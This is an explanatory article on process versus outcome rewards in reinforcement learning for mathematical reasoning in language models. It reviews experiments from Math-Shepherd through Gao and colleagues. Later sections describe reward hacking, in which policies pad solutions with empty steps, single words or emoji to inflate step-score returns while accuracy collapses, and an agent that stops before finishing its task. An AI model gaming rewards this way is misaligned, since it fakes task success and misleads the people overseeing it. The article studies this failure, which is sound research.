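# Process Rewards versus Outcome Rewards in Training Language Models to Reason: The Controlled Experiments

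## How reasoning models are trained with outcome rewards and process rewards

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes solutions to a set of problems, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring text more probable and low-scoring text less probable. Developers use this method to improve multi-step reasoning in mathematics and programming, where a program can often check whether an answer is right. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) lists training on such checkable answers as the newest of three main methods that developers apply after a model's initial training on text.

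An outcome reward gives each solution one number based only on its result, usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A process reward scores the reasoning, usually with a number at the end of each step. Process rewards can carry more information, since a long solution may fail because of a single bad line. They also require a source of step scores, and an automated scorer will sometimes be wrong. Since December 2023, several research groups have each trained the same model with both kinds of reward. Some found large gains from step scores, some found none, and in some experiments training collapsed.

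### Solutions as sequences of steps

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, give an example of the kind of problem involved. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5; what is the numerator? A solution might take six steps:

1. Call the numerator x.
2. The denominator is then 3x − 7.
3. So x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
4. Cross-multiplying gives 5x = 2(3x − 7).
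5. Expanding gives 5x = 6x − 14.
6. Therefore x = 14.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) describes step-by-step reasoning in the terms of reinforcement learning. The language model is a policy, a rule that takes the state (the problem and the steps so far) and produces an action (the next step). Most training code instead treats each token (a word or fragment of a word) as an action, so a step is a run of tokens, typically ending at a line break. A rollout is one complete solution sampled from the policy. Because sampling is random, the same policy produces different rollouts for the same problem, some right and some wrong, and training uses these differences.

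### One training update

An update begins with a batch of problems. The policy writes one or more rollouts for each, and the reward source scores them. The training code then works out an advantage for every token, which measures how much better the solution did than one would have expected at that point. Finally it moves the model's parameters θ a small distance in the direction

$$\hat{g} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\hat{A}_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

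This is the basic policy-gradient formula from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to token a after text s, and the gradient term is the change in parameters that would make that token more probable. The advantage Â multiplies this term, so a positive advantage raises the token's probability, a negative one lowers it, and a larger advantage in either direction has a larger effect. The outer symbol denotes an average over the batch.

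Rewards enter the formula only through the advantage. The return from a step is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the solution. The simplest advantage is this return minus a baseline, which is an estimate of the return the policy normally achieves. Lambert shows that subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the chosen action makes the update less noisy without changing its average direction.

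Suppose a rollout contains an error at step 4, corrects it at step 5 and still reaches the correct answer, 14. Under an outcome reward, the return from every step is 1, including the step with the error. Deciding which steps deserve credit or blame for the result is called the credit assignment problem. Over many rollouts, outcome rewards will still tend to discourage such errors, because they are more common in failed solutions than in successful ones. A good step score would give step 4 a lower return than the steps around it, so training would need fewer rollouts to discourage the error.

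Proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced by Schulman and colleagues, adds two things to the basic formula. The first is a limit on how far one batch can move the policy. PPO tracks the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, and once that ratio has moved more than a set margin (0.2, for example) in the direction the advantage favours, the token stops contributing to the update. The second is a value network, an additional model that estimates the expected return at each token and serves as the baseline. In the simplest form, a step's advantage is the reward at that step plus the change in estimated value across it. If a bad step lowers the estimated chance of success from 0.6 to 0.2, its advantage is −0.4, even when the only reward comes at the end. PPO with a pure outcome reward therefore already assigns credit to individual steps, to the extent that its value network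 is accurate.

That accuracy is hard to get. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, point out that the value network is usually about as large as the policy itself, and that a reward at the last token alone makes it difficult to train a network that is right at every token. Their alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), drops the value network. For each problem the policy writes a group of G solutions (64 in their main run), and the advantage of solution i is its reward r minus the group's mean reward m, divided by the standard deviation σ of the group's rewards:

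$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - m}{\sigma}$$

In a group of eight solutions with two correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct solution gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in a solution gets the same advantage. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and the problem contributes nothing to the update apart from GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference model. Lambert reports that researchers disagree about dividing by the standard deviation. The division gives extra weight to problems that the policy nearly always solves or nearly always fails, so some researchers leave it out, although the rare success on a hard problem may be just what the policy should learn from.

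Shao and colleagues also defined a version of GRPO for step scores. It pools the scores of all steps in all solutions of the group, normalises each by the pool's mean and standard deviation, and gives every token the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end. A token in step 1 of the fraction solution would receive the sum of six scores, and a token in step 6 only one score. Unlike in the outcome version, the update therefore depends on the number of remaining steps as well as their quality.

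### Answer checks, outcome reward models and process reward models

In the experiments, the reward in the formulas above comes from an answer check, an outcome reward model or a process reward model.

An answer check is a rule that compares the final answer with the known one. The answers in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, are all whole numbers, so Uesato and colleagues could check them by exact string matching. The check takes little compute and is hard for a policy to exploit. However, it ignores the steps that led to the answer, so a solution with two errors that cancel out gets full reward.

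An outcome reward model (ORM) predicts whether a solution ends in the right answer. To train one, researchers sample many solutions, label each right or wrong by checking its final answer, and fit the model to the labels. Lightman and colleagues trained their ORM to make this prediction at every token and used the prediction at the last token as the score for the whole solution. Uesato and colleagues found that their ORM's predictions agreed more often with human judgements of whether the steps so far were correct (85% of the time) than with the final-answer labels it was trained on (77%). They suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than computing the answer internally, and they warn that this may be specific to the kind of problem they used. An experiment that trains a policy on ORM scores may therefore already include some feedback on the reasoning.

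A process reward model (PRM) scores each step. It is trained much like an ORM, but with a label for every step instead of one for the whole solution. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, report that these labels come from human graders, automatic procedures or a mixture of the two. They also describe PRMs that need no step labels and instead infer step scores from outcomes. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) uses "process supervision" and "outcome supervision" only for how the data are collected, and "PRM" and "ORM" only for how the reward model is learned, and notes that neither choice determines the other. For example, the most common PRM in the training experiments scores steps but learns only from final answers.

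A PRM also differs from PPO's value network, although both assign numbers to partial solutions. The value network estimates the current policy's future reward, and training updates it as the policy changes. A PRM is typically trained on a fixed set of labels before reinforcement learning begins, and its scores are used as the reward.

### Automatic step labels

Human graders are slow and expensive, especially on hard mathematics. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with a procedure that needs only the known answer to each problem. They define the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". To estimate it, they cut a solution off after the step, have a language model (the completer) finish it N times, and check the N final answers. The step then gets either a hard label, which is 1 if any completion reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise,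 or a soft label, which is the share of completions that reach it.

If two of eight completions succeed, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.25. Both labels are 0 if none succeed and 1 if all succeed, so they differ most for steps from which success is possible but unlikely. Eight completions give a rough estimate of the chance of success. When the true chance is one in four, the soft label has a standard error of about 0.15.

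Both labels measure a step's potential rather than its validity. Suppose that step 5 of the fraction solution mistakenly reads 5x = 6x − 7. If two of the eight completions still reach the correct answer, either by correcting the error or by returning to step 4 and expanding the bracket again, the false step gets a hard label of 1. Conversely, a correct but clumsy substitution may lead to algebra that the completer cannot finish, and then both labels are 0. The labels depend on the completer as well as the step, and a stronger completer would give the same step a higher soft label. In the terms of the previous section, the soft label estimates the completer's value function at that point.

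Human step labels come closer to validity but don't match it exactly. The graders who worked for Uesato and colleagues marked the first step that was incorrect or that had to be undone before the solution could be reached, so their labels combine validity with whether the solution is still reachable. Lightman and colleagues asked for a negative label on any step that was incorrect or unreasonable. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) argues that a model trained on step correctness may overlook where an unfinished solution is heading.

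To measure how often potential and validity disagree, Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps from GSM8K solutions by hand and compared them with the labels from *Math-Shepherd*'s procedure. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four completions, the hard labels were right for 86% of the steps. More completions made the hard labels less accurate, which the researchers attribute to false positives. A simple calculation supports this explanation. If a flawed step still leaves a 5% chance of reaching the answer, the chance of at least one success is about 19% with four completions, 34% with eight and 96% with 64. Soft labels moved closer to the human ones as the number of completions grew. But PRMs trained on the two kinds of label ranked solutions about equally well, and the researchers used hard labels with eight completions for their main experiments because hard labels fit a standard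 language-model training pipeline. The check covered only a small sample of easy problems, so the 86% figure is weak evidence of how accurate the labels would be on competition mathematics, where a completer fails more often.

### The comparisons with hand-labelled steps

Two earlier studies with human labels raised the hope that process rewards would train better reasoners. Uesato and colleagues ran the first broad comparison, on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter model. They used expert iteration, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model generates many candidate solutions, a reward source selects the best, and the model learns to imitate it. After training, final-answer error was nearly the same with an outcome reward model (12.7%) as with a process reward model (12.9%). Both did better than training on the answer check alone, and feedback on the reasoning reduced errors in the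 steps.

Lightman and colleagues then collected about 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Their PRM, built on GPT-4, picked a correct solution for 78.2% of a 500-problem test set, well ahead of an ORM and majority voting. On recent science and mathematics exams, the PRM reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the ORM. The researchers attributed the difference from the earlier tie to their much larger amount of step supervision.

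These results concern the ranking of finished solutions. One fixed model wrote up to 1,860 solutions per problem, and the reward model chose among them. The researchers state that they did not try to improve the model that wrote the solutions with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), was easier to misread as a result about such training, because it describes a model trained "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning" and a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method would also be the more capable one. Ranking is a less demanding test of a reward model than training. A ranker only has to order existing solutions, whereas a policy in training shifts towards whatever its reward model scores highly, including text that earns high scores by mistake. Experiments on a fixed pool of solutions cannot rule out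 this shift towards mistakenly rewarded text, which is called reward hacking.

### What a controlled comparison holds fixed

An experimenter can attribute a difference between two trained policies to the reward only if the rest of the training is the same. Lightman and colleagues did this for ranking in a smaller study, training three series of reward models on identical solutions and varying only the supervision. Experimenters have to keep more things the same in reinforcement learning.

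Experiments that compare process and outcome rewards must start from the same model, because the gain from training depends on the starting point. Uesato and colleagues found that training with an ORM cut final-answer error from 27.8% to 13.8% when the model started with only a few worked examples in its prompt, but only from 14.8% to 12.7% when it had first learned from written solutions. The training problems must also match, because a reward is informative only on problems that the policy sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

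It is hard to hold the training algorithm fixed when comparing the two kinds of reward, because step scores are often used with different procedures. Uesato and colleagues' ORM runs selected the best of 96 complete solutions, while their PRM runs selected the best of 96 candidates at every step and continued from there. The two arms therefore differed in search as well as reward. They also used different reward models to choose answers at test time. The arms nearly tied with those reward models, but when each trained policy wrote a single answer without one, the error rate was 31.2% for the ORM arm and 34.4% for the PRM arm.

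The number of updates matters when comparing methods because one that learns faster will lead early even if both methods end at the same level. Methods trained for the same number of updates can also differ in total compute, because labeling a PRM's training data automatically requires generating several completions for every step.

Tuning effort is the easiest factor to neglect when comparing training methods. Schulman and colleagues searched over the relevant settings for each variant of their algorithm and repeated every run with three random seeds on seven simulated robot tasks. The clipping method scored 0.82 on their normalised scale at its best setting and 0.70 at its worst, while the best rival, a penalty with an adaptive weight, scored 0.74. An experimenter who tuned the rival but ran clipping at its worst setting would have wrongly concluded that the penalty was better. The same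 can happen when a team tunes its new process reward for weeks but runs the outcome baseline with default settings.

Most of the experiments use some selection from four arms:

| Arm | Reward after each step | Reward at the end of the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check only | none | right or wrong |
| ORM | none | predicted chance of being right |
| PRM only | step score | score of the last step |
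| PRM plus answer check | step score | score of the last step, and right or wrong |

The rewards an experiment compares determine what its result can show. Comparing a PRM with an ORM comes closest to isolating the effect of scoring steps, because both are learned models that can make mistakes. Comparing a PRM with the answer check changes both the frequency and the reliability of the reward, so either could explain a worse result for the PRM. Comparing the combined reward with the answer check alone measures what step scores add to a signal developers already have, which is the practical question wherever answers are known. *Math-Shepherd*, the first of the experiments with automatic labels, reported higher accuracy for its PRM than for its ORM under PPO, but did not run PPO with the answer check.

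## The first reported gains: Math-Shepherd and DeepSeekMath

Researchers had little experience of training on step scores when *Math-Shepherd* (Wang and colleagues) appeared in December 2023, and their results were mixed. A month earlier, *Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (Pan, Lialin and colleagues, 2023) had used both ORMs and PRMs as rewards. The PRM-based methods raised accuracy on GSM8K but unexpectedly lowered it on the harder MATH problems, and the results depended heavily on the rule that combined the step scores into a reward. *Math-Shepherd* then reported gains on both benchmarks without any human step labels. In February 2024, *DeepSeekMath* reported a second favourable result with a different algorithm.

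### Math-Shepherd's step-by-step PPO

To build training data for their reward models, Wang and colleagues first trained models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the GSM8K and MATH training sets. They sampled 15 solutions per problem from each model, removed duplicates and labelled every step using the completion procedure. LLemma-7B, an open mathematics model, completed each partial solution eight times. The result was about 170,000 labelled solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. At six steps per solution, that would take roughly 20 million completions, and the researchers list the computation required as a limitation of the method.

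The ORM and the PRM both started from Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and were trained on these solutions. They then supplied the rewards for PPO training of two policies, Mistral-7B and Meta's LLaMA2-7B. Both policies had already been fine-tuned on the written solutions in MetaMATH, an enlarged version of the GSM8K and MATH training sets, and the questions for PPO came from the same collection.

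The conference version of *Math-Shepherd*, published in August 2024, gives formulas for the two rewards. The outcome arm receives the ORM's score at the end of a solution, and the process arm receives the PRM's score at the end of each step. Neither formula includes a check of whether the answer is correct. A third arm, rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT), does use this check. The model writes eight solutions to each question and is then trained to imitate the ones with correct answers.

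The researchers tested every model on the full GSM8K and MATH test sets with greedy decoding, which means that the model always writes the most probable next token. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Training | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Mistral-7B, MATH | LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | LLaMA2-7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMATH only | 77.9 | 28.6 | 66.6 | 19.2 |
| RFT | 79.0 | 29.9 | 68.5 | 19.9 |
| PPO with ORM | 81.8 | 31.3 | 70.8 | 20.8 |
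| Step-by-step PPO with PRM | 84.1 | 33.0 | 73.2 | 21.6 |

The four methods rank in the same order in every column. Most of Mistral-7B's rise from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, the result quoted in the abstract, comes from reinforcement learning in general, not from step scores. PPO with the ORM alone achieved between 61% and 67% of the total gain in each column. Replacing the ORM with the PRM added 2.3 points on GSM8K and 1.7 on MATH for Mistral-7B, and 2.4 and 0.8 points for LLaMA2-7B. Each arm has only one figure, so chance variation between runs could explain part of the smaller gaps.

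This was a fairly clean experiment by the standards of the field. The two PPO arms shared a starting model, a set of questions and an algorithm, and their reward models were trained on the same solutions. However, the arms differed in the total size of the reward as well as its placement. A six-step solution whose steps each score 0.9 has a return of 5.4 in the process arm, whereas an ORM score of 0.9 gives a return of 0.9. Wang and colleagues list a single coefficient, 0.04, for the penalty on drifting from the starting model. If both arms used it, the penalty had less weight relative to the larger returns of the process arm, so that policy could drift further. A run with the ORM and a weaker penalty would have shown whether this freedom contributed to the gain.

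The ranking results allow a rough check on where the advantage came from. Wang and colleagues also used the two Mistral-7B reward models to choose among 256 solutions generated by the policy before PPO. The PRM chose correct solutions for 87.1% of GSM8K problems and the ORM for 86.2%. On a 500-problem sample of MATH, the figures were 37.3% and 36.4%. The PRM led by only 0.9 points on each benchmark when ranking solutions, but by about two points when used to train the same policy. One would expect this pattern if step scores help with credit assignment, which plays no part in ranking, but larger returns could also produce it.

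The same tests showed an early sign of a problem with fixed reward models. Before PPO, the PRM selected answers more accurately on the MATH sample than majority voting, which takes the most common final answer among the 256 solutions. After step-by-step PPO, majority voting rose from 35.1% to 42.3%, while the PRM reached only 41.1%. On GSM8K, the PRM's lead shrank from 3.2 points to 1.0. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original reward model was too weak to supervise the improved policy, and left repeated rounds of training to future work.

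When Wang and colleagues paired 7-billion-parameter generators with reward models of equal size, the reward models' accuracy tended to fall as the number of candidate solutions grew, whereas it rose with 70-billion-parameter reward models. A larger pool contains more wrong solutions that a weak reward model might rate highly, and reinforcement learning carries the same risk. Wang and colleagues therefore recommended using a reward model stronger than the generator for both ranking and supervision, although their own PPO experiments used one of about the same size.

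### DeepSeekMath's process supervision

Shao and colleagues, at the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, built the training set for their reward models using *Math-Shepherd*'s method. The two teams overlapped, since Shao co-wrote *Math-Shepherd* and Wang was a core contributor to *DeepSeekMath*. The second result extends the first to new models and a new algorithm, but it should count for less than a replication by an unconnected group because some of the same people produced it.

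For their process version of GRPO, write r for the PRM's score of step j in solution i, and **R** for the pool of all step scores in the group. The normalised score of the step, and the advantage of a token in step k of the same solution, are

$$\tilde r_{i,j} = \frac{r_{i,j} - \text{mean}(\mathbf{R})}{\text{std}(\mathbf{R})}, \qquad \hat A_{i,k} = \sum_{j \ge k} \tilde r_{i,j}$$

Take a group of two solutions with three steps each. The first is right throughout, and its steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. The second begins equally well but makes an error in step 2, and its steps score 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2. The six scores have a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.30, which gives these values:

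| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right solution, normalised score | +0.78 | +0.45 | +0.78 |
| Right solution, advantage | +2.01 | +1.23 | +0.78 |
| Wrong solution, normalised score | +0.78 | −1.23 | −1.57 |
| Wrong solution, advantage | −2.01 | −2.80 | −1.57 |

With an outcome reward of 1 for the right solution and 0 for the wrong one, every token in the right solution would get an advantage of +1 and every token in the wrong one −1. The process version gives its heaviest penalty to step 2 of the wrong solution, where the error is. The good first step of that solution also gets a negative advantage, because its advantage also counts the failed steps after it. If the right solution opens with the same text, the two updates to that text, +2.01 and −2.01, cancel. The remaining updates make the correct second step more likely and the faulty one less likely.

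The sum can also reward a solution for adding steps that contain no new reasoning. Suppose the right solution restates its conclusion in two further steps, each with a score of 0.9. The pool then has eight scores, with a mean of 0.73 and a standard deviation of 0.28, and the advantage of the solution's first step rises from 2.01 to 2.80. GRPO averages over the tokens in a solution, which reduces the effect of length but does not remove it here. If all steps are equally long, the average advantage of the solution's tokens still rises from 1.34 to 1.75. Normalisation is not guaranteed to prevent such padding, and a later test of normalised step scores failed.

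Shao and colleagues trained their main model by applying GRPO to DeepSeekMath-Instruct 7B, using about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K and MATH. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, and from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese benchmark that had no questions in the reinforcement learning data. These gains measure the effect of the whole training stage, so they don't show how process and outcome rewards compare.

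Shao and colleagues made that comparison on a smaller, 1.3-billion-parameter model. They trained it by GRPO with outcome supervision, by GRPO with process supervision, and by two versions of rejection sampling, and plotted accuracy on two benchmarks during training. GRPO did better with process supervision than with outcome supervision, which the researchers attribute to finer-grained updates. They published only the curves, without a table of final accuracies, so readers can only estimate the margin.

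DeepSeekMath also addresses the problem of a reward model becoming outdated as the policy changes. In its iterative version of GRPO, the reward model continues training on data from the policy's latest solutions, with 10% older data mixed in. The current policy then becomes the new reference model for the drift penalty, and training resumes. Two rounds on the 7-billion-parameter model improved accuracy markedly, mostly in the first round. That fits Wang and colleagues' suspicion that a policy can outgrow its reward model. But each round also resets the reference model, which lets the policy move further from where it began, so the improvement can't be attributed to the updated reward model alone.

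### The missing comparison with an answer check

In both experiments, the outcome-reward runs with PPO or GRPO used rewards from a learned ORM. Neither team ran the same algorithm with rewards from checking the final answer directly, although both had the answers to their training problems and had used them to label the reward models' data. Their results therefore show that a PRM can be a better reward than an ORM, but not whether it is better than checking the answer.

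The distinction matters because an ORM can wrongly predict whether a solution is correct. Wang and colleagues give an example from a Hungarian school-leaving exam, which they used to test ranking. The first term of an arithmetic sequence is 18, and its first six terms have the same sum as its first seven. The seventh term must then be 0, so the common difference is −3 and the 13th term is −18. The ORM gave 0.73 to a correct solution and 0.84 to a wrong one that ended in −8. The PRM gave 0.93 to the last step of the correct solution and 0.38 to that of the wrong one. In reinforcement learning, the ORM's scores would have favoured the wrong solution. The PRM would have corrected this mistake, but so would an answer check, which takes almost no computation.

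A PRM trained on automatic labels also learns to predict whether the final answer is correct. Once the last step has stated an answer, the completer has little left to add, so the label for that step mostly records whether the answer is right. Part of the PRM's advantage over the ORM may therefore come from judging the final answer better rather than from scoring the earlier steps.

*DeepSeekMath* does include training runs that use the answer check, but with a different algorithm. Shao and colleagues sort rewards into "Rule", which checks the answer, and "Model", which uses a trained scorer. Their GRPO runs used a model. They used the rule in rejection sampling to choose which solutions the policy would imitate, including in an online version that draws new solutions from the policy as it improves. GRPO beat online rejection sampling, and the researchers attribute this to updates that vary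 with the size of the reward. However, online rejection sampling also reinforces all correct solutions equally and never penalises wrong ones. GRPO would penalise wrong solutions even with a plain answer check, so it might have achieved much of the same gain without a reward model. *Math-Shepherd*'s RFT arm has a similar limitation, because it differs from the PPO arms in both algorithm and reward.

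The answer check might not have been the stronger baseline, since Uesato and colleagues had trained a worse policy with it than with the ORM. The size and even the direction of the bias in the first comparisons are therefore uncertain.

### An early test with the answer check included

In March 2024, *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du et al.) came closer to the missing experiment. The study used PPO to train Llama-2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters with different rewards. It compared the default reward, the answer check, with an ORM, and tried both sparse rewards, given once at the end, and dense rewards, also given during the solution.

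They built the dense rewards in two ways. One was a rule that rewarded intermediate steps for matching those in a written reference solution. The other used the ORM, which they had trained to predict from a partial solution whether the final answer would be right. Like a PRM, the ORM estimated a step's potential, but it had learned from the results of whole solutions rather than from labels for each step.

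On GSM8K, the researchers ran PPO both on models that had first learned from written solutions and on models that had not. The accuracies with greedy decoding, in per cent, were:

| Reward under PPO | 7B, after written solutions | 13B, after written solutions | 7B, without them | 13B, without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check | 44 | 51 | 32 | 41 |
| Dense, matching reference steps | 43 | 50 | not reported | not reported |
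| ORM, at the end | 46 | 51 | 29 | 38 |
| ORM, dense | 46 | 51 | 29 | 39 |

Making the ORM's reward dense changed accuracy by at most one point. On SVAMP, a second set of simple word problems, it added one point for each model size. Havrilla and colleagues conclude that dense rewards "at best" bring no extra benefit. The reward for matching a reference solution did slight harm, and they think this was probably because it tied the policy too closely to particular solutions in the training set. Some of their other figures support this explanation. With the 7-billion-parameter model, at least one of 96 samples was correct for 77% of problems under the answer check and 71% under the matching reward.

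When the models had already seen written solutions, the ORM was two points better than the answer check for the smaller model and level with it for the larger one. When they had not, the ORM was two to three points worse for both. Early in training in this second setting, the ORM raised accuracy faster than the answer check, and its dense version was faster still, but the answer check overtook both and finished higher. If the researchers had stopped early, they would have reported a gain from dense rewards.

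Havrilla and colleagues also tried step labels much like *Math-Shepherd*'s, though outside PPO. They took solutions from a model trained by expert iteration, completed each partial solution several times, and marked a step as good if enough of the completions, typically at least half, reached the right answer. They then trained a new model to write good or bad steps according to the label it was given, and at test time they gave it only the "good" label. It scored 45% on GSM8K with 7 billion parameters and 51% with 13 billion, below the 48% and 53% of the models that supplied its training data. It often wrote valid steps after a "bad" label, which suggests that it had not learned what the labels meant.

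The researchers attribute the small differences to the policies exploring very little. Whatever the reward, PPO mostly drew on solutions the model could already produce, and a finer score helps little when it applies to the same few approaches. Shao and colleagues saw a related pattern in their 7-billion-parameter model, where reinforcement learning made the majority answer right more often but did not increase the share of problems for which at least one of many samples was right. They infer that training made existing correct solutions more likely without adding to the model's underlying capabilities.

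These results do not refute *Math-Shepherd*. Havrilla and colleagues never used a PRM with automatic step labels as a reward for PPO, and their word problems need only a few steps, which leaves little room for better credit assignment. They also updated only a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. Still, they tested both the answer check and dense rewards under the same algorithm, and the dense rewards did not help.

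By October 2024 other researchers were sceptical. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, wrote that it remained unclear whether reward models add anything to the answer check, and found that an ORM did not. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, put the improvement from automatically trained PRMs over ORMs at only 1–2%, "raising serious doubts over their utility". They cite *DeepSeekMath* for this estimate. It also agrees with *Math-Shepherd*'s table, where the four gaps between the PRM and the ORM average 1.8 points.

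## When process rewards made training worse

In October 2024, Gao and colleagues ran the comparison that *Math-Shepherd* and *DeepSeekMath* had left out. They trained one policy with the answer check alone, and others with the answer check plus scores from an ORM or a PRM. Adding the ORM's scores made no difference. With the PRM's raw step scores added, the policy solved only 11% of MATH problems after one pass through the training questions, less than half as many as before training.

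### Learned rewards on top of the answer check

The researchers used PPO to train the policy, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model. They took the questions and final answers, but not the written solutions, from MathInstruct, a collection of mathematics problems. To build training data for the reward models, they had the larger Qwen2-7B-Instruct write 16 solutions to each question and kept only the questions with both right and wrong solutions. They gave the steps hard labels by *Math-Shepherd*'s procedure, using eight completions per step from the 7-billion-parameter model. The PRM started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as the policy, although Wang and colleagues had recommended a reward model stronger than the policy.

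Every trained policy received the answer check. For a solution with K steps, the total reward was

$$R = 5c + \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k$$

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and r is the reward after each step. With raw step scores, r is simply the PRM's score, a number between 0 and 1, so a right answer was worth as much as five perfect steps. PPO also subtracted a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

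Training lasted five epochs (passes through the questions). Gao and colleagues tested the policies on MATH both with greedy decoding and with sampling, in which the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Reward | Greedy | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Answer check | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Answer check + ORM | 30.57 | 27.12 |
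| Answer check + raw step scores, epoch 1 | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Answer check + normalised step scores, epoch 2 | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| Answer check + normalised step scores, epoch 5 | 12.36 | 12.84 |
| Answer check + step scores with Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Answer check + step scores with Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Answer check + step scores with Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

Clip and Delta are the researchers' own corrections to the step scores. The other figures without an epoch come from the end of training. The researchers gave an early figure for raw step scores because performance deteriorated badly in later epochs.

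The ORM policy finished within 0.1 points of the answer-check policy on both measures, and its solutions were about the same length. Gao and colleagues suggest that an ORM adds nothing when a program can check the answer, because the ORM only estimates what the check measures exactly. An ORM also gives one score per solution, so a policy cannot raise its reward by adding steps. The experiment did not test an ORM as a replacement for the answer check, which is how *Math-Shepherd* used one.

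Normalising the scores as in *DeepSeekMath* delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. At epoch 2, the policy scored about a point below the final answer-check policy with greedy decoding and matched it with sampling. Its accuracy fell sharply from the third epoch. Normalisation penalises low-scoring filler but still rewards repeated steps that score above the mean. A policy may need longer to find such steps, which would explain the delay. The result does not directly contradict *DeepSeekMath*, because the test used PPO instead of GRPO and included the answer check, but it shows that a short run can miss the failure.

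### How empty steps earn reward

The collapse happens because the return adds up positive step scores. After finishing a step, the policy receives no more scores if it ends the solution, but perhaps 0.9 more if it writes another step. The tokens that open another step therefore have a higher return than the token that ends the solution, so the update makes them more probable. The next batch contains longer solutions, and the same difference in return leads the next update to lengthen them further. PPO's value network learns to predict the larger returns, but this doesn't remove the difference between continuing and stopping.

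Six extra steps that the PRM scores at 0.9 each add 5.4 to the reward, more than a right answer does. Even steps scored at only 0.13 add more than a right answer once there are 39 of them. If the step scores had a smaller weight, more steps would be needed to outweigh a right answer, but the researchers did not report runs with other weights.

In one example, the collapsed policy had to find the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. Its solution opened with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which contained no mathematics but scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps were each a single word or an emoji and scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The total return was 146.42. No step can score above 1 and a right answer adds only 5, so the solution must have had more than 140 steps. When returns are that large, the answer check has little influence on the update, which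 probably explains why accuracy fell below its starting level.

Gao and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the PRM, which fails to give meaningless repetition a low score. That criticism is fair when the PRM gives high scores to steps without content. But automatic labels measure whether the right answer is still reachable, and repeating a correct line usually leaves it reachable. Even a PRM that predicted its labels perfectly would therefore give high scores to many redundant steps, and a policy rewarded with the sum of the step scores would still gain by adding such steps.

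It is less clear why *Math-Shepherd*'s process arm avoided this failure, since it had no answer check to offset the step scores. Weaker control over drift probably does not explain the failure in the later experiment, because the drift penalty had a higher coefficient there (0.1) than in *Math-Shepherd* (0.04). *Math-Shepherd* used a larger PRM, with 7 billion parameters, and its policies had already learned from written solutions, both of which may have helped. Its training may also have stopped before padding became dominant.

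*Math-Shepherd*'s labels do not prevent padding. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of PRM on its published data and used each as the only reward for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The reward climbed quickly while accuracy fell. The solutions became long, and a measure of repeated phrases came close to its maximum. This is good evidence that padding was not limited to one small model or one team's training code.

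Similar failures have occurred outside mathematics. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to write critiques, with a process reward for their similarity to human critiques. Late in training, the model repeated the same critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports the same pattern in a video-editing agent trained on both rewards. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before producing a final result. Lowering the process reward's weight to zero partway through training lessened the problem.

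### Length penalties and averages

A natural response is to charge for length. Gao and colleagues tested this idea on artificially padded solutions before using any correction in training. They started from a solution to a word problem about sharing 220 baseball cards and padded it in three ways:

- adding nonsense steps such as "Step done" at the end
- repeating a step from the middle
- repeating the last sentence, which states the answer

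They then compared each padded version's return with the original's as the number of repetitions grew. Under raw step scores, the versions with nonsense steps or a repeated middle step had far higher returns than the original.

A length penalty, which subtracts a constant for each step, also failed to stop the model from repeating steps. If the constant is 0.2, a repeated step that scores 0.9 still adds 0.7 to the total reward. A constant above 0.9 would stop this repetition, but sound steps that score below the constant would then lower the total reward too.

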